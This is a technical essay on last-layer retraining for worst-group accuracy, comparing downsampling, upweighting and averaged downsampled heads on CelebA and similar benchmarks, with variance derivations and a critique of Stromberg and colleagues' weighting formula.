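The nominal number of features may greatly overstate the difficulty. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to recognise straight hair in CelebA, and found that three combinations of its features carried 99% of the variance. When applying their theory, they use this "effective" dimension instead of the nominal one, although they call the choice heuristic. Three is close to the four combinations that were enough for Chaudhuri and colleagues on CelebA.

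A feature with little variance can still cause overfitting, because an unpenalized head can give it a very large weight. A penalty or a short training run makes this less likely. So the effective dimension depends on both the features and how we fit the head.

As a rough illustration, we can put the effective sample sizes for half of CelebA's split, 364 and 1,316, into the two-class formula. Suppose that the error with unlimited data would be 10%:

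| Features that matter | Error, upweighting | Error, downsampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 0.1 points |
| 30 | 10.4% | 11.5% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 11.4% | 15.6% | 4.2 points |

When Stromberg and colleagues retrained heads on half of CelebA's split, the mean worst-group errors differed by less than 0.1 points. In this model, a gap this small would mean that the penalized heads relied on only a few feature combinations. The real data have four groups, unequal noise and a different loss, so we can't infer the exact number from the table. But the table shows how downsampling could discard almost three-quarters of the effective sample with nearly the same average accuracy.

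## Why repeated downsampling runs give different results

Stromberg and colleagues suggest that downsampling has higher variance because the dataset is smaller and because the majority examples are chosen at random. These two causes are largely the same, since a head fitted to 91 random photographs out of 4,267 varies exactly as much as a head fitted to 91 newly collected ones.

### Data variance and selection variance

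Suppose we could collect a new retraining set $D$ as often as we liked and downsample each one many times. Let $T$ be any result of the retraining, such as one of the head's weights or its WGA. The law of total variance splits the variance of $T$ into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(T)=\underbrace{\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[T\mid D]\right)}_{\text{data variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(T\mid D)\right]}_{\text{selection variance}}.$$

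Here $\mathbb{E}[T\mid D]$ is the average result over all possible draws from one retraining set. Data variance is how much that average changes from one retraining set to another. Selection variance is how much the result changes between draws from the same retraining set. Hill and colleagues use a version of downsampling that keeps the same subset throughout training, so the draw causes differences between runs but not within one.

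Upweighting doesn't draw a random subset, so its selection variance is zero as long as the solver always finds the same head. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) points out that last-layer retraining can make the objective strongly convex, in which case it has exactly one minimum. An L1 penalty alone doesn't guarantee a single minimum, but having more than one is very unlikely when the features vary continuously. Upweighting still has data variance, because training on new photographs would give a different head.

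*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compares five methods of fitting heads to CelebA and Waterbirds features. Two of the methods used L-BFGS, a solver with no random steps, and their worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of exactly zero across seeds. One of these two closely resembles upweighting, because it weights each example by how badly the original network did on it. The other three methods, two of which subsample the data, had standard deviations of up to 2.7 points.

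Some solvers have random steps. Stromberg and colleagues use scikit-learn, whose solvers for the L1 penalty process the data in a random order and stop slightly short of the exact minimum. This may be why upweighting has a spread of 0.07 points on Waterbirds and retraining with no balancing has a spread of 0.5 points on CelebA, even though neither method draws a random subsample. The CelebA spread could come from a single photograph of a blond man near the decision boundary being classified differently between runs.

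### One loss described twice

In the simplest case, we average one feature with variance $\sigma^2$ over all $n$ examples in a group. This average has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

Now suppose we keep only $m$ of the examples, chosen at random, and average those. For a given group, this average varies around the full average with variance

$$\frac{s^2}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance among the $n$ examples we happened to collect. The factor in brackets falls to zero when $m=n$, because there is then nothing left to choose. Over many datasets $s^2$ averages out to $\sigma^2$, so the selection variance is $\sigma^2(1/m-1/n)$. Adding the data variance gives

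$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The left side is the variance we would get from $m$ newly collected examples. Selection variance is therefore the entire increase in variance from using $m$ examples instead of $n$. Adding a separate term for the smaller dataset would count the same variance twice.

Half of CelebA's validation split has about 4,267 non-blond women, of whom downsampling keeps 91. The variance of their average is 47 times as high as it would be with all 4,267, and 98% of it is selection variance. The table shows the same calculation for every group, in thousandths of $\sigma^2$:

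| Group | Available | Kept | Data variance | Selection variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 4,267 | 91 | 0.23 | 10.75 | 10.99 |
| Non-blond men | 4,138 | 91 | 0.24 | 10.75 | 10.99 |
| Blond women | 1,437 | 91 | 0.70 | 10.29 | 10.99 |
| Blond men | 91 | 91 | 10.99 | 0 | 10.99 |
| Balanced average of all four | 9,933 | 364 | 0.76 | 1.99 | 2.75 |

Under downsampling, 72% of the variance of the balanced average comes from the random selection of examples. The other 28% equals the variance under upweighting, so the selection variance is the same loss that the effective sample sizes measure.

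Fixing the random seed hides selection variance without removing the loss it causes. Everyone who runs the code gets the same 364 photographs and the same head, but that head is no closer to the ideal one than a head trained on any other draw would be.

### From averages to heads

Part of this result holds exactly for any head, including logistic regression with any penalty. If the examples in each group are independent draws from the same population, a random 91 of them have the same distribution as 91 new ones. The weights and WGA of a downsampled head therefore have the same variance as those of a head fitted to a new, balanced dataset of 364 photographs.

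The split between data variance and selection variance is less certain. For a simple average, the mean over all possible draws equals the full-data average, which upweighting also uses. Logistic regression isn't linear, so the mean of many downsampled heads generally differs from the upweighted head. The difference is small when examples far outnumber features.

CelebA is far from that situation, with 364 photographs and 2,048 features after downsampling. The L1 penalty can also keep a feature in one draw and drop it in the next. Stromberg and colleagues found in *Thumb on the Scale* that downsampling has a higher error when examples are scarce, so it can change the average result as well as make results vary more between runs. The 72% is a rough guide to the share of selection variance for a real head, and the true share could be quite different.

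### What the ± figures measure

When the group labels are correct, the runs by Stromberg and colleagues differ only in the downsampling draw and small solver effects, so their ± figures measure selection variance. The ±0 for upweighting on CelebA means that the same data gave the same result in every run, but a different set of 9,933 photographs might not give that result.

Reruns on a single retraining set can give a misleading comparison of the two methods. Based on the averages in the table, the standard deviation across such reruns would be $0.045\sigma$ for downsampling and zero for upweighting. With a new retraining set for each run, it would be $0.052\sigma$ for downsampling and $0.028\sigma$ for upweighting, a ratio of only 1.9.

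Reruns also don't capture the largest source of uncertainty in upweighting, which is the small number of blond men. Every run uses the same 91 men, and a different 91 might change the head considerably. The published ± figures don't include this uncertainty for either method.

Welfert and colleagues ran a simulation suited to measuring both kinds of variance. They generated ten datasets and repeated the training step ten times on each. The variance between runs on the same dataset estimates selection variance. The variance between the ten dataset averages estimates data variance plus a tenth of the selection variance. However, they reported results averaged over all the runs.

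On a real benchmark, we can't easily collect new datasets, but we could resample the retraining set with replacement within each group and refit the head each time. This would give at least a rough estimate of data variance for both methods, and it would take little compute because the features stay the same.

When the group labels are noisy, the ± figures also include variation from which labels are flipped, since this differs by seed. Even upweighting has a standard deviation of 0.67 points on CelebA at a 5% flip rate.

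At that rate, about 72 of the 1,437 blond women in the retraining set are mislabeled "male". Together with the roughly 86 blond men whose labels stay correct, they form an apparent group of about 158. Upweighting gives everyone in this group a weight of about 16, compared with 1.8 for the other blond women. Each seed gives the high weight to a different set of about 72 women, so upweighting now also depends on a random selection. Downsampling is affected by both the label flips and the random draw of examples, and its standard deviation is 1.83 points. Neither figure includes data variance, since every run uses the same photographs.

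### Two spreads for one method

The published paper by Stromberg and colleagues gives two results for fitting a head to a single downsampled set on CelebA with correct labels. The main results give 86.05 ± 0.84%, while an appendix on model averaging gives 84.11 ± 3.25%. The second standard deviation is almost four times the first.

One possible reason is that the main figure describes averages of several runs. The paper describes ten training runs for each of ten noise seeds and, according to its appendix on experimental design, the standard deviation is taken across seeds. If each seed's value is the average WGA of ten runs, the spread should be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, which would reduce 3.25 to 1.03. A standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter, so 0.84 would be unsurprising.

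This explanation is an inference from how the paper describes its runs, and it fails on two of the other three benchmarks in the appendix:

| Benchmark | Main results | Appendix, single draw | Main spread expected from averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.05 ± 0.84% | 84.11 ± 3.25% | 1.03 |
| CMNIST | 95.73 ± 0.58% | 95.76 ± 0.33% | 0.10 |
| Waterbirds | 92.14 ± 0.99% | 91.59 ± 0.61% | 0.19 |
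| CivilComments | 80.66 ± 0.21% | 80.47 ± 0.33% | 0.10 |

On CMNIST and Waterbirds, the spread in the main results is larger than the single-draw spread, though it should be less than a third as large. The two experiments may have used different penalty strengths, which could change both the mean and the spread. On CelebA, the means differ by 1.9 points, which is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

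The larger spread should apply when fitting a single downsampled head on CelebA. Welfert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.1 points over ten runs, close to 3.25. That is about six of the 180 photographs of blond men.

### Error from the test set

The test set adds another kind of error that reruns don't show, because every run uses the same test photographs. If a head would classify 86% of all blond men correctly, its accuracy on a random 180 of them has a standard error of

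$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times0.14}{180}}\approx2.6\text{ points}.$$

The upweighted result of 86.11 ± 0% on CelebA is therefore compatible with a true accuracy for blond men between about 81% and 91%. More seeds would not narrow this range. The other benchmarks have more test examples in their smallest groups, so their standard errors are smaller. At the WGAs that Stromberg and colleagues report, the standard error for the smallest group would be about 0.8 points on CMNIST, 1.1 on Waterbirds and 1.5 on MultiNLI.

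The standard error is smaller when we compare two heads on the same photographs, because only the photographs they disagree on affect the difference. If two equally good heads disagree on ten of the 180 blond men, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. A one-point lead on CelebA would still be very weak evidence about which head is better on new photographs.

### Why variance lowers worst-group accuracy

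The accuracy measured in a single group is usually an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) assumes this and notes that the variance typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But measured WGA is the minimum of several groups' estimates, so it is biased downward even when each estimate is unbiased.

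To see why, let $A_1,\dots,A_G$ be the measured accuracies. Their minimum can never exceed any one of them, so its average can't exceed the average of any one of them either:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g A_g\right]\le\min_g\mathbb{E}[A_g].$$

The expected minimum accuracy equals the lowest expected group accuracy only if the same group always has the lowest accuracy, ties aside. Otherwise, a group that isn't truly the worst sometimes has the lowest accuracy by chance. If all the groups have the same true accuracy and independent Gaussian errors of the same size, the minimum is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the true accuracy with four groups and 1.27 below it with six.

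Octadion and colleagues saw this bias in coverage, a related measure. Their classifiers output a set of possible labels for each example, and coverage is the share of examples whose set includes the correct label. They chose a separate threshold for each group, aiming for 90% coverage in every group. Coverage averaged 90.2% over the groups, but the worst group was 1.8 to 4.5 points below that average. Noise alone would produce a gap of about this size even if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%.

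More groups make the problem worse. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) models group accuracies as independent draws from one distribution and concludes that expected WGA can only fall as the number of groups grows, particularly when the groups are small. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that the same noise biases common measures of group differences upward, so they can indicate a disparity even when a model performs equally well on every group, and proposes a corrected estimator.

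The bias also depends on how clearly one group is the worst. Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, when comparing prompts for language models. On CivilComments, which they divided into eight identity groups, the worst group stayed the worst in fewer than half of the random resamples of the test data. On MultiNLI, which they divided into ten genres, it stayed the worst in about nine out of ten resamples. The estimated minimum fell furthest below the true minimum where the worst group was least stable.

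Test-set noise affects upweighting and downsampling about equally, because both use the same test examples. Selection variance hurts only downsampling, because each draw produces a head with slightly different group accuracies, and WGA is the lowest of them. Average WGA can therefore fall even if the average accuracy of every group stays the same.

Suppose two groups have accuracies that vary independently from draw to draw, with the same standard deviation and a Gaussian distribution. Average WGA then falls below the average accuracy of the worse group by:

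| Gap between the groups' average accuracies | Standard deviation of 1 point | Standard deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.56 points | 1.69 points |
| 2 points | 0.05 points | 0.88 points |
| 6 points | Less than 0.01 points | 0.15 points |

Real group accuracies are probably not independent. A head that is slightly more likely to predict "blond" does better on blond men and worse on non-blond women. If the accuracies of two equally accurate groups moved in exactly opposite directions, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, average WGA would fall by 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 if they were independent. The size of this loss for downsampling on CelebA depends on how much lower accuracy is for blond men than for the next-worst group, which we can't work out from WGA alone.

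## Averaging over repeated downsamplings

Selection variance comes from the random choice of subset, so averaging over several draws reduces it. DFR downsamples ten times, fits a head to each subset and averages the ten heads. If the head were a simple average of the data, averaging over infinitely many draws would give exactly the upweighted result. A real head should come close to that result, but averaging can't remove the errors that all the draws share.

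### The procedure

With the penalty strength already chosen, the method has four steps:

1. Downsample the retraining set to get one balanced subset.
2. Fit a head, with weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, to this subset using the ordinary unweighted loss.
3. Repeat both steps until there are $K$ heads.
4. Average the weights and the constants to get a single head, $\bar w=\frac1K\sum_k w_k$ and $\bar b=\frac1K\sum_k b_k$.

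Kirichenko and colleagues say they use $K=10$ to include more of the available data. On CelebA's full validation split, one draw uses 728 photographs. Ten draws use about 4,870 different photographs on average, a quarter of the split, including 48% of the blond women but only 19% of the non-blond women. Stromberg and colleagues describe the averaging as an attempt to reduce variance. The two reasons are equivalent, because selection variance comes from leaving data out.

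Averaging the weights gives the same predictions as averaging the scores of all $K$ heads:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot z+b_k)=\bar w\cdot z+\bar b.$$

Averaging the weights of the ten heads gives a single head with 2,049 parameters, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Because the score is linear in the weights, this head's score equals the average of the ten heads' scores, provided that all the heads use the same feature scaling. Averaging the heads' probabilities or taking a majority vote could give slightly different predictions, and would require running all ten heads on every new example.

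Stromberg and colleagues object that averaging makes the final model more complex to train, but the extra work is small for a linear head. Ten CelebA subsets contain 7,280 rows in total, fewer than the 19,867 that a single upweighted fit uses.

Averaging also complicates the choice of penalty strength. The script *dfr evaluate spurious*, from the follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues, averages 20 heads by default, but it chooses the penalty using single heads. It fits them on repeated draws, adds up their worst-group accuracies for each strength and keeps the strength with the highest total. This finds the best penalty for one head. An average of many heads would probably do better with a weaker penalty, since averaging already removes some of the variance that the penalty is meant to limit.

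### The variance after K draws

Let $T_k$ be a result of draw $k$, such as one of the head's weights. Once we have collected the retraining set $D$, the draws are independent of each other, so averaging $K$ of them divides the selection variance by $K$. The data variance stays the same:

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}T_k\right)=\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[T\mid D]\right)+\frac1K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(T\mid D)\right].$$

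This is exact for the head's weights, its intercept and its score on any given example, but it is only a guide for worst-group accuracy because that isn't a linear function of the head.

For the balanced average of one feature on half of CelebA's split, where each group has variance $\sigma^2$, the formula gives:

| Draws averaged | Standard deviation, reruns on the same data | Standard deviation, new data each time | Effective sample size |
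|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.045\sigma$ | $0.052\sigma$ | 364 |
| 3 | $0.026\sigma$ | $0.038\sigma$ | 703 |
| 5 | $0.020\sigma$ | $0.034\sigma$ | 864 |
| 10 | $0.014\sigma$ | $0.031\sigma$ | 1,043 |
| 20 | $0.010\sigma$ | $0.029\sigma$ | 1,164 |
| No limit | 0 | $0.028\sigma$ | 1,316 |

The bottom row is also the result for upweighting, because with enough draws every example in a group appears equally often and the average over draws becomes the average over the whole group. For a group mean, repeated downsampling is therefore a slow way to calculate what upweighting gives directly. Ten draws recover 79% of upweighting's effective sample size, and reaching 95% would take about 50.

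Reruns on the same data overstate the benefit of averaging. Averaging over ten downsamplings cuts the standard deviation between these reruns by a factor of 3.2, but cuts the standard deviation with new data by a factor of only 1.7.

### What averaging leaves behind

Every subset contains the same 91 blond men. In the calculation above, they account for 90% of the variance that remains after unlimited draws. They could also cause all the heads to overfit in a similar way, because each subset is small enough to be separable and, without a strong penalty, each head can memorize these men's peculiarities. Averaging over different draws of women and non-blond men won't cancel out this overfitting.

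Small subsets also bias logistic regression, and the bias survives averaging. Take an unpenalized head with a single yes/no feature. Its weight is the log-odds of the feature in one class minus the log-odds in the other. Suppose 10% of the larger class have the feature, and two draws happen to contain 5% and 15%. The two shares average to exactly the right value, but the log-odds don't:

$$\frac12\left(\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}+\ln\frac{0.15}{0.85}\right)\approx-2.34,\qquad \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}\approx-2.20.$$

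The averaged weight is off by 0.14. Averaging more draws would estimate the biased value more precisely, but only larger subsets would bring the average closer to −2.20. Some of this bias is harmless, since multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same number doesn't change any predictions. The bias matters when it affects some features more than others.

The L1 penalty adds another difference from a single fit to all the data. If a feature has a weight of 0.4 in three of the ten heads and zero in the other seven, its weight in the averaged head is 0.12. In a single upweighted head, the feature's weight would be either zero or a value fitted to the whole dataset. The averaged head therefore usually has more nonzero weights than any of the ten, and many of them are small. This may be better or worse than selecting fewer features, depending on how many are informative.

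Averaging also doesn't restore the original class proportions. *Infinite random forests for imbalanced classification tasks* (2024) proves that a nearest-neighbour estimator averaged over undersampled data is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the right answer as the data grow. This is probably because undersampling changes how common each class appears. The change is intended for WGA, but it makes a balanced head's probabilities wrong for the original population. On CelebA, both DFR and upweighting would overstate the probability that a typical photograph shows a blond person.

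### Tests of averaging

Kirichenko and colleagues varied the number of heads in DFR. Their appendix gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Heads averaged | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.21 ± 1.82% | 85.09 ± 1.49% |
| 3 | 92.88 ± 0.45% | 88.64 ± 1.90% |
| 5 | 91.73 ± 1.25% | 87.80 ± 1.17% |
| 10 | 93.13 ± 0.29% | 88.02 ± 1.82% |
| 20 | 92.89 ± 0.19% | 88.37 ± 2.02% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that averaging helps, especially on CelebA, and that the improvement levels off as more heads are averaged. Averaging three heads already gave the full gain on both datasets, although there was an unexplained dip with five.

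The standard deviation fell on Waterbirds, roughly as the formula predicts, but not on CelebA. The most likely reason is that the CelebA runs used different trained networks. In the paper's main results, the WGA of the original networks varied by 2.8 points between runs, which could only happen if the networks differed. If the networks also differed between runs here, averaging heads within a run could not remove that source of variation.

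Stromberg and colleagues ran a similar test with $K=10$, repeating it ten times and including noisy attribute labels. They didn't test MultiNLI.

| Labels flipped | Heads | CelebA | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Single | 84.11 ± 3.25% | 95.76 ± 0.33% | 91.59 ± 0.61% | 80.47 ± 0.33% |
| | Averaged | 87.33 ± 0.46% | 96.12 ± 0.21% | 91.78 ± 0.68% | 80.45 ± 0.43% |
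| 5% | Single | 81.56 ± 3.05% | 94.42 ± 0.55% | 91.40 ± 0.51% | 80.11 ± 0.47% |
| | Averaged | 83.78 ± 1.33% | 95.08 ± 0.25% | 91.81 ± 0.81% | 80.27 ± 0.35% |
| 10% | Single | 76.44 ± 3.82% | 94.31 ± 0.34% | 91.34 ± 0.65% | 80.64 ± 0.61% |
| | Averaged | 79.22 ± 2.14% | 94.62 ± 0.41% | 92.06 ± 0.62% | 80.73 ± 0.57% |
| 15% | Single | 78.67 ± 4.67% | 94.26 ± 0.64% | 91.78 ± 0.48% | 80.53 ± 0.57% |
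| | Averaged | 78.67 ± 3.78% | 94.42 ± 0.54% | 91.78 ± 0.68% | 80.64 ± 0.64% |
| 20% | Single | 76.89 ± 3.06% | 93.41 ± 0.73% | 91.00 ± 0.78% | 80.45 ± 1.10% |
| | Averaged | 77.33 ± 3.03% | 93.75 ± 0.59% | 91.84 ± 0.67% | 80.57 ± 0.86% |

With correct labels, averaging raised mean WGA on CelebA by 3.2 points, or about six more of the 180 blond men classified correctly, and cut the standard deviation to a seventh. Both measures improved slightly on CMNIST. The standard deviation rose on Waterbirds and CivilComments with correct labels, although Stromberg and colleagues write that averaging reduced variance on every dataset. Across all 20 comparisons, averaging lowered the standard deviation in 14 and raised mean WGA in 17.

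The Waterbirds and CivilComments results are both hard to reconcile with the formula. If only the random draw changes between runs, averaging ten heads should cut the standard deviation on Waterbirds from 0.61 to about 0.19 points, but it rose to 0.68. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but one accurate enough to show a threefold fall. The runs probably differed in some other way, such as which half of the validation split they used for retraining.

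On CelebA, averaging loses most of its benefit at high label noise. It raised mean WGA by 2.2 points with 5% of labels flipped and 2.8 with 10%, but by zero with 15% and 0.4 with 20%. The standard deviation of the averaged heads rose from 0.46 to about 3 points, almost the same as for single heads.

We should expect this if all ten subsets in a run share the same wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped, about 290 of the 360 people labeled as blond men would actually be women. Blond men are the smallest group by label in the retraining set, so every subset includes all 360 people, and averaging over the subsets does not remove the effect of these wrong labels.

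It is less clear whether averaged downsampling beats upweighting. With correct labels, the averaged heads beat the upweighted heads in the paper's main results by 1.2 points on CelebA and by 0.9 points on both CMNIST and Waterbirds, but trailed by 0.6 points on CivilComments. On CMNIST and Waterbirds, a single downsampled head already had most of that lead.

However, the two sets of results may not be comparable. With 10% of CelebA's labels flipped, single downsampled heads scored 83.0% in the main results but 76.4% in the averaging test. Such a large difference for nominally the same method suggests that some settings had changed. That could also explain why the averaged heads were 3.2 points behind upweighting at that noise level.

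### Under-bagging and its theory

Methods for imbalanced classes have long used averaging like DFR's. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains models on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. EasyEnsemble, by Xu-Ying Liu, Jianxin Wu and Zhi-Hua Zhou, draws several subsets of the larger class, trains a boosted classifier on each subset plus all of the smaller class, and combines the outputs. In *Class Imbalance, Redux* (2011), Byron Wallace and colleagues argued for combining undersampling with bagging instead of weighting the loss. This combination is now often called under-bagging.

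Bagging a linear model can be unnecessary, because averaging over random subsets drawn without regard to class has the same effect as a ridge (L2) penalty of the right strength. Takahashi (2024), in *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, asks whether this also holds when the subsets are balanced. If it did, DFR could replace its ten heads with one head and a better-tuned penalty.

The analysis covers two classes with centres in opposite directions from the origin and independent noise of variance $\Delta$ in every feature. The head is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. As in *Thumb on the Scale*, the numbers of features and examples grow together. Takahashi derives the results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not rigorous. The predicted distributions of scores closely matched those in simulations with 8,192 features.

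For a new example, the score of a head averaged over $K$ draws behaves like

$$B\pm m+\sqrt{q}\,\xi+\sqrt{\frac{v}{K}}\,\eta,$$

where the sign depends on the example's class, and $\xi$ and $\eta$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance $\Delta$. $B$ is the head's constant, $m$ measures how well its weights line up with the true difference between the classes, $q$ is the average squared weight after unlimited averaging, and $v$ is the selection variance of the weights. Only the last term depends on $K$.

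Balanced subsets make $B$ zero, and the accuracy in both classes is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\Delta\,(q+v/K)}}\right).$$

For any fixed penalty, averaging raises accuracy as long as the head is better than chance. Selection variance makes results differ between runs and also makes the typical head worse, because random errors in the weights push some examples across the decision boundary.

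We can apply this formula roughly to the CelebA result. If blond men behaved like one of the model's classes, $v$ would have to be about 26% of $q+v$ for ten draws to raise their accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3%. Unlimited draws would then raise it to about 87.7%, so ten would already give most of the gain. This fits the early levelling-off that Kirichenko and colleagues saw.

Takahashi compares the methods by the harmonic mean of the two class accuracies. When the larger class grew and the smaller one stayed the same size, this score improved steadily with averaging but did not change with a single downsampled head. A ridge penalty can't give a single head the same improvement, because one subset contains no information from the examples it leaves out. Balanced averaging therefore does more than substitute for ridge regularization, unlike ordinary bagging of linear models.

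Averaging helped most when the smaller class had few examples, the larger class had many, and the noise was low. With a very weak penalty, it also helped near the point where a balanced subset stops being separable. The head is very sensitive there to which examples the draw includes, and averaging removes the peak in $v$ as a share of the total.

How weighting compares with averaging depends on how the weights are chosen. When Takahashi tuned the class weights and the penalty, weighting came within about 1% of unlimited averaging. With the default weights, which are inversely proportional to class size, weighting did far worse when the smaller class was very small and the larger one very large. Averaging didn't need this tuning because it used subsets with equal numbers from each class.

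A test on real images showed the same pattern. Takahashi trained logistic regression to distinguish T-shirts from shirts in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel clothing images. The training data always had 50 T-shirts, while the number of shirts ranged from 51 to 3,000. Performance with the default weights dropped quickly as the number of shirts grew, while tuned weights and averaging performed similarly throughout. Tuning used another 400 labeled images, eight times the number of T-shirts used for training.

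These results seem to conflict with the last-layer experiments by Stromberg and colleagues, where default weights tied with single downsampling. The most likely explanation is that fewer features matter in the last-layer experiments. In Takahashi's model, every feature is equally noisy, and default weights failed when the smaller class had few examples per feature. CelebA's smallest group, blond men, also has few examples relative to the 2,048 features, but an L1-penalized head may rely on only a few combinations of them. Takahashi's model also has no second attribute and uses a ridge penalty, so we can't use it to predict how averaging and default weights would compare on blond men.

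Takahashi's analysis treats the features as fixed, as last-layer retraining does. Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification*, use the replica method to study how balancing affects the features themselves. They find a case in which training without resampling or reweighting learns the best features, whatever the loss. Their toy model has imbalanced classes but no spurious attribute. Still, the result is consistent with training the feature extractor on the original data and balancing the data only when training the head.

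## How large the weights should be

Upweighting avoids the random draw but requires choosing the weights. The usual choice, the inverse of each group's share, is optimal only with unlimited data. With limited data, the best weights can be larger or smaller, depending partly on whether the goal is low worst-class error or low average error. Tuning the weights on three benchmarks raised worst-group accuracy by one to six points.

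### Equalizing the errors of two classes

In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg and colleagues derive the weight that gives both classes the same error in their Gaussian model with squared error. The larger class has a weight of 1 and the smaller class has a weight of

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the smaller and larger class, and $\delta$ is the number of features per example. The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. The second term corrects for overfitting. It disappears when the classes are equal in size or when there are far more examples than features.

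Combining the terms gives a simpler form. With $d$ features and class sizes $n_+$ and $n_-$,

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{2\pi_--\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}=\frac{n_--d/2}{n_+-d/2}.$$

The rule is to subtract half the number of features from each class size before taking the ratio. With 1,000 examples, 100 features and 100 examples in the smaller class, the weight is $850/50=17$ instead of the usual $900/100=9$.

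The correction can be explained by leverage, a standard idea in regression. An example's leverage is the fraction of its error that the head removes by training on it. If the leverage is 0.5, the example's training error is half what it would be if the head hadn't trained on it. The leverages of all the examples add up to the number of features, ignoring the head's constant.

When both classes have the same error on new data, the paper's equations imply that each class has half the total leverage. In the example, that is 50 per class, so the leverage is 0.5 for each example in the smaller class and about 0.056 for each example in the larger one. Training errors are therefore half as large as errors on new data in the smaller class, and 94% as large in the larger class. The usual weight doesn't account for this difference, and correcting for it requires a weight of 17, because $17\times100\times0.5$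 and $900\times0.944$ are both about 850.

This also explains why no finite weight is enough once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi_+$. At that point, half the number of features equals the number of examples in the smaller class, so each of those examples would need a leverage of 1. The head would then fit them perfectly, leaving no training error for the weight to multiply. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the smaller class, this happens at 200 features. In simulations beyond this limit, Stromberg and colleagues found that the smaller class had the higher error whatever the weight.

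### How much the correction gains

Solving the paper's equations for both weights gives the following errors. The first row is the example above, and the second is a setting that Stromberg and colleagues plot.

| Smaller class's share | Features per example | Distance between class means | Usual weight | Error with usual weight, smaller / larger class | Formula's weight | Error with formula's weight, both classes |
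|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 4 standard deviations | 9 | 5.07% / 3.36% | 17 | 5.01% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 4 standard deviations | 4 | 5.65% / 4.09% | 7 | 5.51% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4 standard deviations | 9 | 6.58% / 3.74% | 33 | 7.30% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 2 standard deviations | 9 | 26.9% / 16.6% | 17 | 22.6% |

In the second setting, Stromberg and colleagues' weight lowers the worst-class error by only 0.14 points compared with the usual weight, the ratio of priors, and raises the larger class's error by 1.4 points. They nevertheless write that it "strongly outperforms the conventional ratio of priors". In the first setting, it lowers the worst-class error by 0.06 points. That error would be 20.7% with no weighting, so the usual weight already gives almost all of the improvement.

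In the third row, the formula's weight does worse than the usual one on both classes. A very large weight makes the head depend heavily on a few examples, and the extra noise can hurt more than the better balance helps. The paper's proof that the formula's weight is optimal assumes that increasing the weight always helps the smaller class. That is false in the third row and not quite true in the first, where the lowest worst-class error is about 4.97%, at a weight near 13.

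Stromberg and colleagues note in an appendix that the best weight is smaller than the one their formula gives when the classes are far apart. They consider this unimportant because the errors are very small in that case, but errors of 6.6% and 7.3% are not negligible. The earlier comparison with downsampling used the formula's weight, so it understates how well upweighting can do with 0.15 features per example.

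The correction is much more useful when the classes overlap heavily. In the last row, it lowers the worst-class error by 4.3 points.

### Tests on photographs

Stromberg and colleagues also tested the formula on real images. They finetuned a ResNet-34, then refitted its last layer with squared error and a range of weights. For each subsample size, they drew ten uniform random subsamples of the retraining data. One task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA, which appears in 21% of the photographs. The other was to tell airplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10, with airplanes making up 9% of the data.

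For the number of features, Stromberg and colleagues again used the effective dimension, which they estimated by counting principal components (uncorrelated combinations of features). It was 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10, which gives the following weights:

| Task | Examples | Usual weight | Formula's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight hair | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Straight hair | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
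| Airplanes and trucks | 90 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Airplanes and trucks | 20 | 10.1 | 21.5 |

With 20 examples, the formula's weight gave a lower worst-class error than the usual weight on both tasks. These results are noisy because a sample of 20 contains only one or two airplanes. With 1,000 CelebA photographs, the two weights were almost identical and neither was the best, possibly because the validation and test photographs differ slightly.

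A third task, telling deer from horses, tested the formula's limit. The smaller class made up 17% of the data, and the features had an estimated dimension of 9. With 20 examples, that is 0.45 features per example, above the limit of 0.34. As the theory predicts, no weight up to 60 made the two classes' errors equal.

The weight the formula gives depends heavily on the estimated dimension. The largest last layer in these experiments had 512 features. If all of them counted toward the dimension, even 1,000 CelebA photographs would be too few for a finite weight, because 210 examples of straight hair are fewer than half of 512.

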